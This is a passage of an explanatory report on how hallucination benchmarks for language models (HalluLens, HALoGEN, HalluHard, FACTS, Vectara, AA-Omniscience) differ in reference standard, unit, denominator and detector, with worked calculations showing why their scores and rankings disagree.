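|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | Unsupported | Unsupported |
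| Web search that finds the report | Supported | Contradicted |
| Web search that finds the newspaper | Contradicted | Supported |
| The report, supplied with the request | Supported | Contradicted |

The open web covers far more subjects than Wikipedia, so it is the natural choice for testing factual accuracy. But search results can change from one day to the next, and they depend on the wording of the query. A query based on the claim about March may favour pages that also mention March, and so bring up the misprint.

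LongWiki, the long-answer task in HalluLens, checks answers only against Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues exclude web search because it would check answers against the latest facts instead of what the model learned in training. The checker starts with the page the question came from and adds pages whose titles contain names mentioned in the question. It divides these pages into short passages and picks the five most similar to each claim.

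This works well for claims about the subject of the question, but less well for others. In an answer about a character in a novel, a model might correctly add the novelist's year of birth. If the question didn't name the novelist, the checker may never open the novelist's page and so count the correct year as unsupported. PreciseWikiQA largely avoids this problem because its questions specify which fact to give, whereas a model writing a long answer chooses which facts to include.

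A benchmark can also use a different source for each type of request. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) does this with 10,923 prompts in nine tasks, which the table combines into six groups.

| Task | Prompts | What the checker uses |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise or simplify a text | 2,278 | The supplied text |
| Write a biography | 682 | FActScore |
| Write a Python program | 1,085 | The Python Package Index, a public catalogue of software packages |
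| Find references for a false claim | 1,780 | Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers |
| Describe a meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped | 1,500 | An LLM judge that decides whether the model went along with the request |
| Answer questions with a fixed answer or list | 3,598 | A program with the correct answers |

Ravichander and colleagues apply the strict faithfulness rule to the first group, while most of the other tasks test factual accuracy. A correct sentence about where someone was born could therefore count as a hallucination in a summary but as a supported fact in a biography. GPT-4's share of hallucinated facts ranged from 4% to 86% across tasks, so the results are more useful task by task than as an average.

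Specialised sources make checking faster and more exact, but they can be used to check only narrower claims. The Python Package Index can show that a package exists, but not that it does what the program needs. The result can also change if someone registers a package under a name that models often invent, because a program that imports it will then pass. This false pass would be worse for the user than an error message, because an attacker could have put harmful code in the package.

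Checkers that use language models also make mistakes. Ravichander and colleagues labelled 100 items by hand for each of three tasks. Their labels matched the automatic verdicts for 91% of items in summarisation, 92% in simplification and 83% in the impossible meetings task. The researchers acknowledge that sources can conflict and that someone using a different source might reach a different verdict.

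Many of the nonexistent package names that models produced also appeared in large public collections of training text, so the models may have learned them there. But when models named the wrong universities for US senators, the correct information was often in the training text. Cleaner training data might therefore reduce the package errors, but would do less to reduce the errors about senators.

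### Why precision alone rewards short answers

The share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports is called *precision*. A model can raise its precision by saying less, since it can keep the facts it is surest of and leave out the rest. LongWiki therefore also reports *recall at 32*, which is the number of supported claims divided by 32, up to a maximum of 100%. Bang and colleagues took this measure from SAFE. The third score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the other two:

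F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one answer makes 4 claims, all supported, and another makes 40, of which 32 are supported. The short answer has a precision of 100%, a recall of 12.5% (4/32) and an F1 of 22%. The long one has a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% (32/32) and an F1 of 89%. The short answer therefore scores higher on precision but much lower on F1.

Some of LongWiki's results show the same pattern. The scores are averages over 250 questions, and the models date from 2024.

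| Model | Precision | Recall at 32 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 84.9% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.2% | 59.0% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57.0% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.9% | 74.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.8% | 74.1% | 60.1% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the second-highest precision of the 13 models tested but only the fifth-highest F1. Its recall corresponds to about 19 supported claims per question, compared with 24 for Qwen2.5-14B. Users might prefer Haiku for a few dependable facts and Qwen for a fuller account that they plan to check.

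The number 32 is a choice about how long a good answer should be. If the designer had chosen 4, the short answer in the example would have scored 100% on all three measures and beaten the long one. A fixed number also sets the same target for every question, although some need only a paragraph. Despite its name, recall doesn't measure whether an answer includes the important facts, so a biography could reach full recall with 32 correct statements about its subject's school years.

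For tasks that call for an answer, HALoGEN's overall measure, the *utility score*, multiplies the share of prompts that the model answers by the average share of supported facts in those answers. A model that answers 80% of the prompts, with 75% of the facts in each answer supported on average, scores 0.60. Refusals lower the score, but short answers don't, because a correct answer with one fact counts as much as a correct page.

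### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

HALoGEN's reference task checks only whether a paper with the cited title exists. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a model can also cite a real paper for something the paper doesn't say, and they leave that problem to later work.

HalluHard, published in February 2026, tests for both errors. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each of the three turns includes an instruction to the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

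Outside coding, the judge runs two checks on each claim. The *reference* check is whether the cited source exists and the model has described it correctly. The *content* check is whether the source supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that cites the SimpleQA paper as evidence that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation is correct, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails the content check.

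This test applies both standards. Checking that a cited source exists tests factual accuracy, and checking that it supports the claim tests faithfulness, though to a document the model chose. Neither check establishes that the source is right, so a model that cites the Halden report for the March opening date would pass both even if the report has the date wrong.

On research questions, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. It also reduced reference failures for GPT-5.2 with thinking enabled, from 28.1% to 6.4%, but that model's content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

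A claim that cites an invented source fails both checks, because the source can't support it. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a correct source but say something it doesn't support.

| Model on research questions | Wrong or missing source | Correct source, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
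| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

For GPT-5.2, web search removed most of the bad references, but the share of correct sources that did not support the claims they were cited for stayed almost unchanged. Users are less likely to notice an unsupported claim than a bad reference, because the link opens to a real paper and they have to read it to find the problem.

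The difference between the two models may come partly from the kinds of sources they cite. Fan and colleagues report that Claude cites more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT more often cites research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs. The models can't open PDFs from the links they find, so GPT may be describing papers it has seen only in part. The score measures how well a model and its search tool together cite sources, so a better PDF reader could improve it without any change to the model.

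Web search didn't always help. On legal questions, it lowered Claude's rate from 44.8% to 33.0% but raised GPT's slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. On coding, GPT's rate fell from 32.2% to 15.8%, while Claude's rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

Errors can also carry over from one turn to the next. Outside coding, models tended to hallucinate more in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later. The model generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own incorrect citations, which it may treat as correct. A single-turn benchmark can't detect this carryover. In coding, hallucination rates fell over the conversation, probably because follow-up questions were narrower, such as a request to fix one function.

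HalluHard's questions are meant to be difficult, and half of those on research come from little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations, so hallucination rates are much higher than on well-documented topics. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family without web search on LongFact, the question set that accompanied SAFE. A user who asks about familiar subjects should expect a much lower error rate than HalluHard's, though perhaps not as low as 1%.

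In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to guess about the real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure subject leaves enough traces in the training data for a model to attempt an answer, but too few for the answer to be reliable. This might also explain some of the errors about little-known papers in the main test.

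The judge requires each extracted claim to come with a reference, so statements without a citation apparently don't count. A model could therefore lower its rate by citing sources only for its safest claims. Fan and colleagues also left out Gemini with web search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, so the ranking omits a major system for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

They use the citations to estimate whether an answer is grounded in what the model learned. This improves on treating Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, but a citation doesn't prove where the model got a fact. People often remember a fact correctly but misremember where they read it, and a model may similarly cite the wrong source for a correct fact. The claim would then fail the check even though the training data supports it, which is still the right result for a user who needs to follow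 the citation.

### Counting claims or whole answers

If each claim has a probability *e* of being wrong, and an answer contains *n* independent claims, the probability that the answer contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If 2% of claims are wrong, errors are independent, and each answer has 12 claims, then 21.5% of answers (1 − 0.98¹²) are expected to contain at least one wrong claim. The same model could therefore have a hallucination rate of 2% by claim and 21.5% by answer.

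| Claims per answer | 0.5% of claims wrong | 2% of claims wrong | 10% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 9.6% | 41.0% |
| 12 | 5.8% | 21.5% | 71.8% |
| 30 | 14.0% | 45.5% | 95.8% |

Counting errors per answer instead of per claim can change which model ranks first. A model with 2% of its claims wrong and 12 claims per answer makes an error in 21.5% of its answers. A model with 3% of its claims wrong but only five claims per answer does worse per claim but better per answer, with errors in 14.1% of its answers.

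Real errors are rarely independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of a biography may be wrong. Suppose 100 answers contain 1,200 claims, of which 24 are wrong. The share of answers with an error is 2% if all 24 wrong claims are in two answers, but 24% if each is in a different answer. It is therefore safer to calculate the error rates for claims and for answers directly from the labelled claims than to use the formula to convert one to the other.

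A per-answer rate also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag 30.6% of 12-claim answers in which every claim is supported. A person or a stronger judge should check a rejected claim before a benchmark fails the whole answer because of it.

Benchmarks that all count claims can still report different error rates if they average them differently. HALoGEN calculates the share of unsupported claims in each answer, then averages the shares, so short and long answers have equal weight. Suppose one answer has two claims, one of them unsupported, and another has 18 claims, all supported. The average of the two shares is 25%, but pooling the claims gives a rate of 5%, because only one of the 20 is unsupported.

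HalluHard limits the influence of long answers by judging at most five randomly chosen claims from each one. In the legal, research and medical domains, it uses 100 of the opening questions and collects three answers per conversation, which gives up to 1,500 claims per domain for each model. Fan and colleagues say that this also reduces the advantage of giving fewer, less informative claims. However, a model that makes only five safe claims per answer can still beat one that makes 30 and takes more risks. The 1,500 claims are also not fully independent, because they come from only 100 conversations and errors can repeat within a conversation.

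For coding, HalluHard's judge scores each response as a whole, because an earlier line may define a function that looks invented on its own. The judge marks a response as hallucinated if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, or uses a nonexistent argument. All 200 coding conversations, or 600 responses, are scored this way.

HalluHard's headline rate for a model is the average of its rates in four domains. The rates for legal cases, research and medicine are per claim, while the rate for coding is per response. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search averages 30.2%, from 33.0% for legal cases, 29.6% for research, 29.2% for medicine and 29.0% for coding. If research answers had only five independent claims each, a 29.6% error rate per claim would put at least one error in about 83% of them, whereas the judge detected errors in 29% of coding responses.

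## Comparing scores across benchmarks

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model on AA-Omniscience's closed-book questions, but on Vectara's summaries it has the highest rate of the four current models at the top of this table. A dash means the table's sources give no score.

| Model | Vectara, new board | AA-Omniscience | FACTS Grounding, answers that failed | HalluHard |
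|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12.1% | 4.3% (v1.1, High) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.9% | 50.3% (v1.1) | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.7% | 49.8% (v1.1) | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 60.8% (v1.1) | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | – | 31.0% | – |
| GPT-5 | Above 10% | 81% (original set, high reasoning) | 30.4% | – |
| Grok 4 | Above 10% | 64% (original set) | 45.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 37.9% | 30.2% (with web search) |

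The figures for the first four models come from a commercial tracker dated November 2026. Artificial Analysis's page for AA-Omniscience confirms the 4% rate for Argon at its High setting. It also gives Claude Opus 5.5 a Net Score of 48 at its Max setting. Combined with the tracker's rate of 50.3%, that score implies an accuracy of about 65%, which is consistent with the 66% listed for the model's Xhigh setting. The two GPT-6 rates on AA-Omniscience and all four Vectara rates come only from the tracker.

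The older models' scores come from the benchmarks' own publications, all of which predate the four newer models. Vectara and Artificial Analysis published their scores in November 2025, and HalluHard's date from February 2026. The FACTS scores are from December 2025, when *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combined an updated FACTS Grounding with three other tests.

Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience comes mostly from declining to answer. Its Net Score is outside the top three, so it is no higher than 46. Together with a hallucination rate of 4.3%, this means Argon answered fewer than half the questions correctly and only 2% to 4% of all questions wrongly. It abstained on the rest or gave partial answers. Recognising what it doesn't know helps a model little when it summarises an article, because everything it needs is in the text. Errors in a summary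 come from changing what the article says or adding to it.

### The rank correlation for four models

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of models, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The calculation ranks the models on each test, here with 1 for the lowest hallucination rate, and takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks.

| Model | Vectara rank | AA-Omniscience rank | *d* | *d*² |
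|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 18. For *n* models, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), so here it is 1 − (6 × 18)/(4 × 15) = −0.8.

Four models are too few for this result to show that models which are good at one test are bad at the other. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, 8 give a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction, so two unrelated tests would produce a result this extreme a third of the time.

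The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the data. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are half a percentage point apart on AA-Omniscience, well within the sampling error, and swapping their order would change the correlation to −1. Adding a fifth model with the lowest rate on both tests would instead change it to +0.1.

### Evidence from more models

The FACTS results allow a better check, because Cheng and colleagues tested the same 15 models on FACTS Grounding, which uses documents, and FACTS Parametric, which has 2,104 short closed-book questions with answers on Wikipedia. The correlation between the models' scores on the two tests is +0.28. With 15 models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.52 one time in twenty, so +0.28 is too weak to show any relation.

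FACTS Parametric publishes each model's accuracy and abstention rate, from which hallucination rates can be calculated. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the questions correctly and abstained on 13.3%, so it was wrong on 31.0%. The AA-Omniscience formula divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, which gives GPT-5 a rate of 31.0/44.3, or 70%. When all 15 models are ranked by this rate, the correlation with their ranking on FACTS Grounding is +0.05. Dividing wrong answers by all questions instead gives +0.43. How far the two tests appear to agree therefore depends on the denominator.

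Neither figure supports a general inverse relation. If the 15 models were a random sample, a correlation of +0.05 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.5 and +0.5, but not with −0.8. But several of the models come from the same company and probably share training methods, so the sample isn't random. The tests also differ from Vectara's and Artificial Analysis', so scores on those two could still be more strongly related.

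The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* covers more models. It evaluates 37 Chinese and American models on both factual and faithfulness hallucinations, and ranks two versions of GPT-5 first and second. An overall ranking doesn't show whether the models that made few errors of one kind also made few of the other. Finding that out would require correlating the two sets of scores.

Benchmarks that measure faithfulness to a supplied text can also disagree with each other. On Vectara's original leaderboard, GPT-4o hallucinated in 1.5% of its summaries and a later version of DeepSeek-R1 in 7.7%. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates of 15.85% for GPT-4o and 9.78% for the same version of R1, so the order is reversed. The two leaderboards use different detectors, and FaithJudge's also includes tasks other than summarization.

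### Which differences arithmetic can correct

Six differences between benchmarks account for most of the disagreement between their scores.

| Difference | What would make the scores comparable |
|---|---|
| Reference standard | Labelling the same outputs again under the other standard |
| Task and material | Running both models on the same material |
| Unit (claims or whole answers) | Arithmetic, if the benchmark publishes its labels for each claim |
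| Denominator | Arithmetic, if the benchmark publishes its counts |
| Detector | Arithmetic, if the detector's error rates for each model are known; otherwise scoring the same outputs with one detector |
| Version | Running or scoring the models again on one version |

The choice of test questions can have a very large effect on the hallucination rate. Valjakka and colleagues used the same three chatbots, human annotator and rule throughout. They found a rate of 30.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 72.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and neither rate could be calculated from the other.

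Scores also depend on how designers select questions. Cheng and colleagues kept a question for FACTS Parametric only if five open models had all failed to answer it correctly.

Converting scores to the same denominator is simple, but it doesn't remove the other differences between benchmarks. Calculated with the AA-Omniscience formula, GPT-5's hallucination rate on FACTS Parametric is 70% and Grok 4's is 81%. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5's rate is 81% and Grok 4's is 64%. The order reverses even though both benchmarks use closed-book questions and the rates are calculated the same way. The benchmarks differ in their questions, graders and prompts, and may also differ in the model settings they used.

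The denominator matters most when readers see a rate without its definition. In April 2026, press coverage of GPT-5.5 reported a hallucination rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57% on AA-Omniscience. The hallucination rate applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of 43%). A reader could easily take the rate to mean that 86% of the model's answers were wrong, which is impossible if 57% were right.

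The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* explains that the rate is a ratio. It gives the model a benchmark score of 20 points, which matches its 57% accuracy minus the 37% of questions it answered wrong. The article's claim that GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers more often than its peers also holds as a share of all questions. The article gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 26 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a score of 33, and says that GPT-5.5 knew more than its peers. If both had an accuracy below 57%, Claude answered less than 31% of questions wrong and Gemini less than 24%.

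### The effect of changing only the detector

Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* shows how changing only the detector affects scores. In early 2025, the company scored the same summaries with HHEM and with pairs of LLM judges that followed the FACTS Grounding method.

| Detector | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
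| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

R1's hallucination rate was almost four times V3's when measured by HHEM, but about one and a half times when measured by the judges. OpenAI's o1 ranked behind GPT-4o on HHEM but ahead of it with every pair of judges. The gaps between those two models amount to five to nine summaries out of about 1,000, so their order could be due to chance.

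Changing the judges can also shift every score on a leaderboard. FACTS Grounding v2 uses the same requests and documents as v1 but replaces the three original judges with two new ones. Cheng and colleagues tested the old and new judges on 320 responses that people had already rated. The published precision and recall figures are enough to recover the counts.

| Rated by | Share of the 320 responses accepted |
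|---|---|
| People | 79% |
| The three v1 judges, on average | 86% |
| The two v2 judges, on average | 70% |

A model that gave exactly these responses would score about 16 points lower on the new version, before any penalty for failing to address the request. The new judges caught far more of the ungrounded responses, but they also rejected more of the good ones. This is a reason to compare FACTS Grounding scores only within the same version.

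Cut-offs have the same effect in older automatic methods. Valjakka and colleagues list several papers that label short answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the stored answer. The cut-off for a correct answer is 0.3 in some of these papers and 0.5 in others. If the stored answer is "George Eliot", the response "The novel was written by George Eliot" scores 0.44, so it would count as correct under the lower cut-off and as a hallucination under the higher one.

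### Why reasoning models score badly on Vectara's summaries

Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, have had high hallucination rates on both of Vectara's leaderboards. On the new one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was not among the 25 best models. If reasoning models misreport documents more often, a firm should avoid them for summaries, but the problem is less serious for many uses if they mostly add correct background that is not in the document.

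Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* compares the hallucination rates of four reasoning models with those of similar models that do not reason. The gap was large for DeepSeek (14.3% against 3.9%) and Alibaba's Qwen (16.1% against 3.0%), but under one percentage point for OpenAI's and Google's models, so any effect of reasoning varies greatly between developers.

Vectara then tested whether R1's reasoning text caused its hallucinations. It added the reasoning R1 had written for each article to V3's prompt and had V3 write the summary. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, slightly below its usual 3.9%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate was 1.5%. R1's reasoning therefore did not make V3 hallucinate like R1, but the experiment does not show how that reasoning affects R1 itself, because the two models were trained differently.

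Vectara's Ofer Mendelevitch gave that training as the explanation in Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*. He argued that developers must take care to preserve a model's other abilities when they train it to reason, and that DeepSeek had not done this well enough. His account fits the differences between developers, but neither of Vectara's articles tests it.

Vectara also suggested that R1 "overhelps" by adding correct details that the article lacks. One article named the hosts of *Weekly Idol*, and R1's summary added that the programme was South Korean. In another, police had found "plants" in an elaborate "grow house", and R1 called it a cannabis grow house. The first addition is background knowledge and the second is an inference from the article, but Vectara classed both as benign.

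To see how common such additions were, Vectara picked 50 articles where HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people then reviewed both summaries of each article.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with any hallucination | 46 | 19 |
| Benign only | 33 | 7 |
| More serious | 13 | 12 |

R1 did much worse than the other model on these articles under a strict rule, but the two were almost level under a lenient rule that accepts benign additions. This is the best direct evidence that R1's high rate came largely from added detail. The result can't be generalized to all of R1's summaries, because Vectara used HHEM's verdicts to choose the articles. Vectara acknowledges that this selection would make benign additions look more common than they are if HHEM is especially sensitive to them.

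The LLM judges' lower rates for R1 seem to support the same explanation, since such judges often accept true additions. But they also missed serious errors, so R1's 3% to 4% rate under these judges is not a reliable measure of its serious errors. A judge with a simple prompt agreed with the reviewers on only 14% of R1's 50 summaries. It therefore flagged at most about seven of the 46 with hallucinations and must have missed at least six of the 13 serious ones.

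Evidence on newer models is mixed. Ding and colleagues found that most of GPT-5's doubtful sentences depended on outside knowledge and were not fabricated, which fits the same pattern. On Vectara's old leaderboard, however, GPT-5 had a lower hallucination rate with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning. On FACTS Grounding, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 36.2% and 29.3%, below the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 at 45.6%. But GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (74.2%), which scored highest among OpenAI's and Google's "Pro" models, are also reasoning models.

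None of this shows how much of the reasoning models' high hallucination rates on Vectara's new leaderboard comes from harmless additions. To find out, Vectara would have to label a random sample of the new summaries by type of failure, for both reasoning models and other models.

### What a combined score hides

The FACTS Score is the plain average of a model's accuracy on FACTS Grounding, FACTS Parametric, FACTS Search and FACTS Multimodal. FACTS Search tests models on questions that usually need a web search, and every model uses the same search engine. FACTS Multimodal tests models on questions about images. An answer passes only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the image, a human-written list of facts, or common knowledge.

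Models with nearly the same average can suit completely different uses.

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |

On average, o3 scores less than a point higher than Claude. But Claude is 26 points better at staying within a document, and o3 is 26 points better at recalling facts. A firm that summarises its clients' reports would therefore choose Claude despite its slightly lower average. Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the four tests separately.

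Equal weights also don't give the tests equal influence. Scores on FACTS Parametric, which tests recall, range from 15.8% to 76.4%, while those on FACTS Search range only from 60.0% to 83.8%, so differences on FACTS Parametric affect the average most. The 15 models' ranking by FACTS Score has a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on FACTS Parametric, but only 0.52 with their ranking on FACTS Grounding. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second on FACTS Grounding but eighth overall.

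The average also gives no credit for abstaining. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the closed-book questions and was wrong on about 16%, the lowest share of the 15 models. Its accuracy was also 16%, which put it second from last on that test. It would have done much better on a benchmark that penalised wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues do publish abstention rates alongside accuracy.

Missing scores make averages even harder to compare. Suppose a website has only the document and search scores for Claude Opus 4.5, and averages whatever scores it has for each model. Claude's average would rise from 51.3 to about 67.7, moving it from sixth place to second even though its answers hadn't changed. A table with missing scores should compare models only on the tests they have all taken.

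### Details to publish with a score

A score can be compared with another only if readers know how both came about. A benchmark's publisher should give these details:

- The benchmark's version and the date of the run.
- The exact model, its reasoning setting and any tools it could use. Cheng and colleagues' overall table gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking 74.5% on search, while their detailed search table gives "Claude 4.5 Sonnet" 69.8%. These may be two settings of one model, and a reader who copied the wrong figure would be almost five points out.
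- The reference standard, with the rules for true additions and for statements that correct the source.
- The number, length and subject of the documents or questions, and any filter for difficulty.
- The full prompt. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested varied and paraphrased prompts on eight factuality benchmarks and found that results were unstable across a wide range of models.
- The unit counted, and the average number of claims or words per answer.
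- The raw counts of correct, incorrect, partial and declined responses, or of supported and unsupported outputs and refusals.
- The detector or grader, with its version, instructions and cut-off, and its error rates against human labels for each model.
- The margin of error.

An invented entry shows how readers can use these details. A model at its high reasoning setting, without web search, receives 500 company reports and summarises 490 of them. Human reviewers find unsupported statements in 49 summaries. Of these, 12 contradict the report, 22 contain only true additions, and 15 contain additions that are false or impossible to check. The strict rate is 10.0% (49 out of 490). A reader who accepts true additions can calculate a rate of 5.5% (27 out of 490), and one who needs a summary of every report can count the ten refusals as failures and get 11.8% (59 out of 500).
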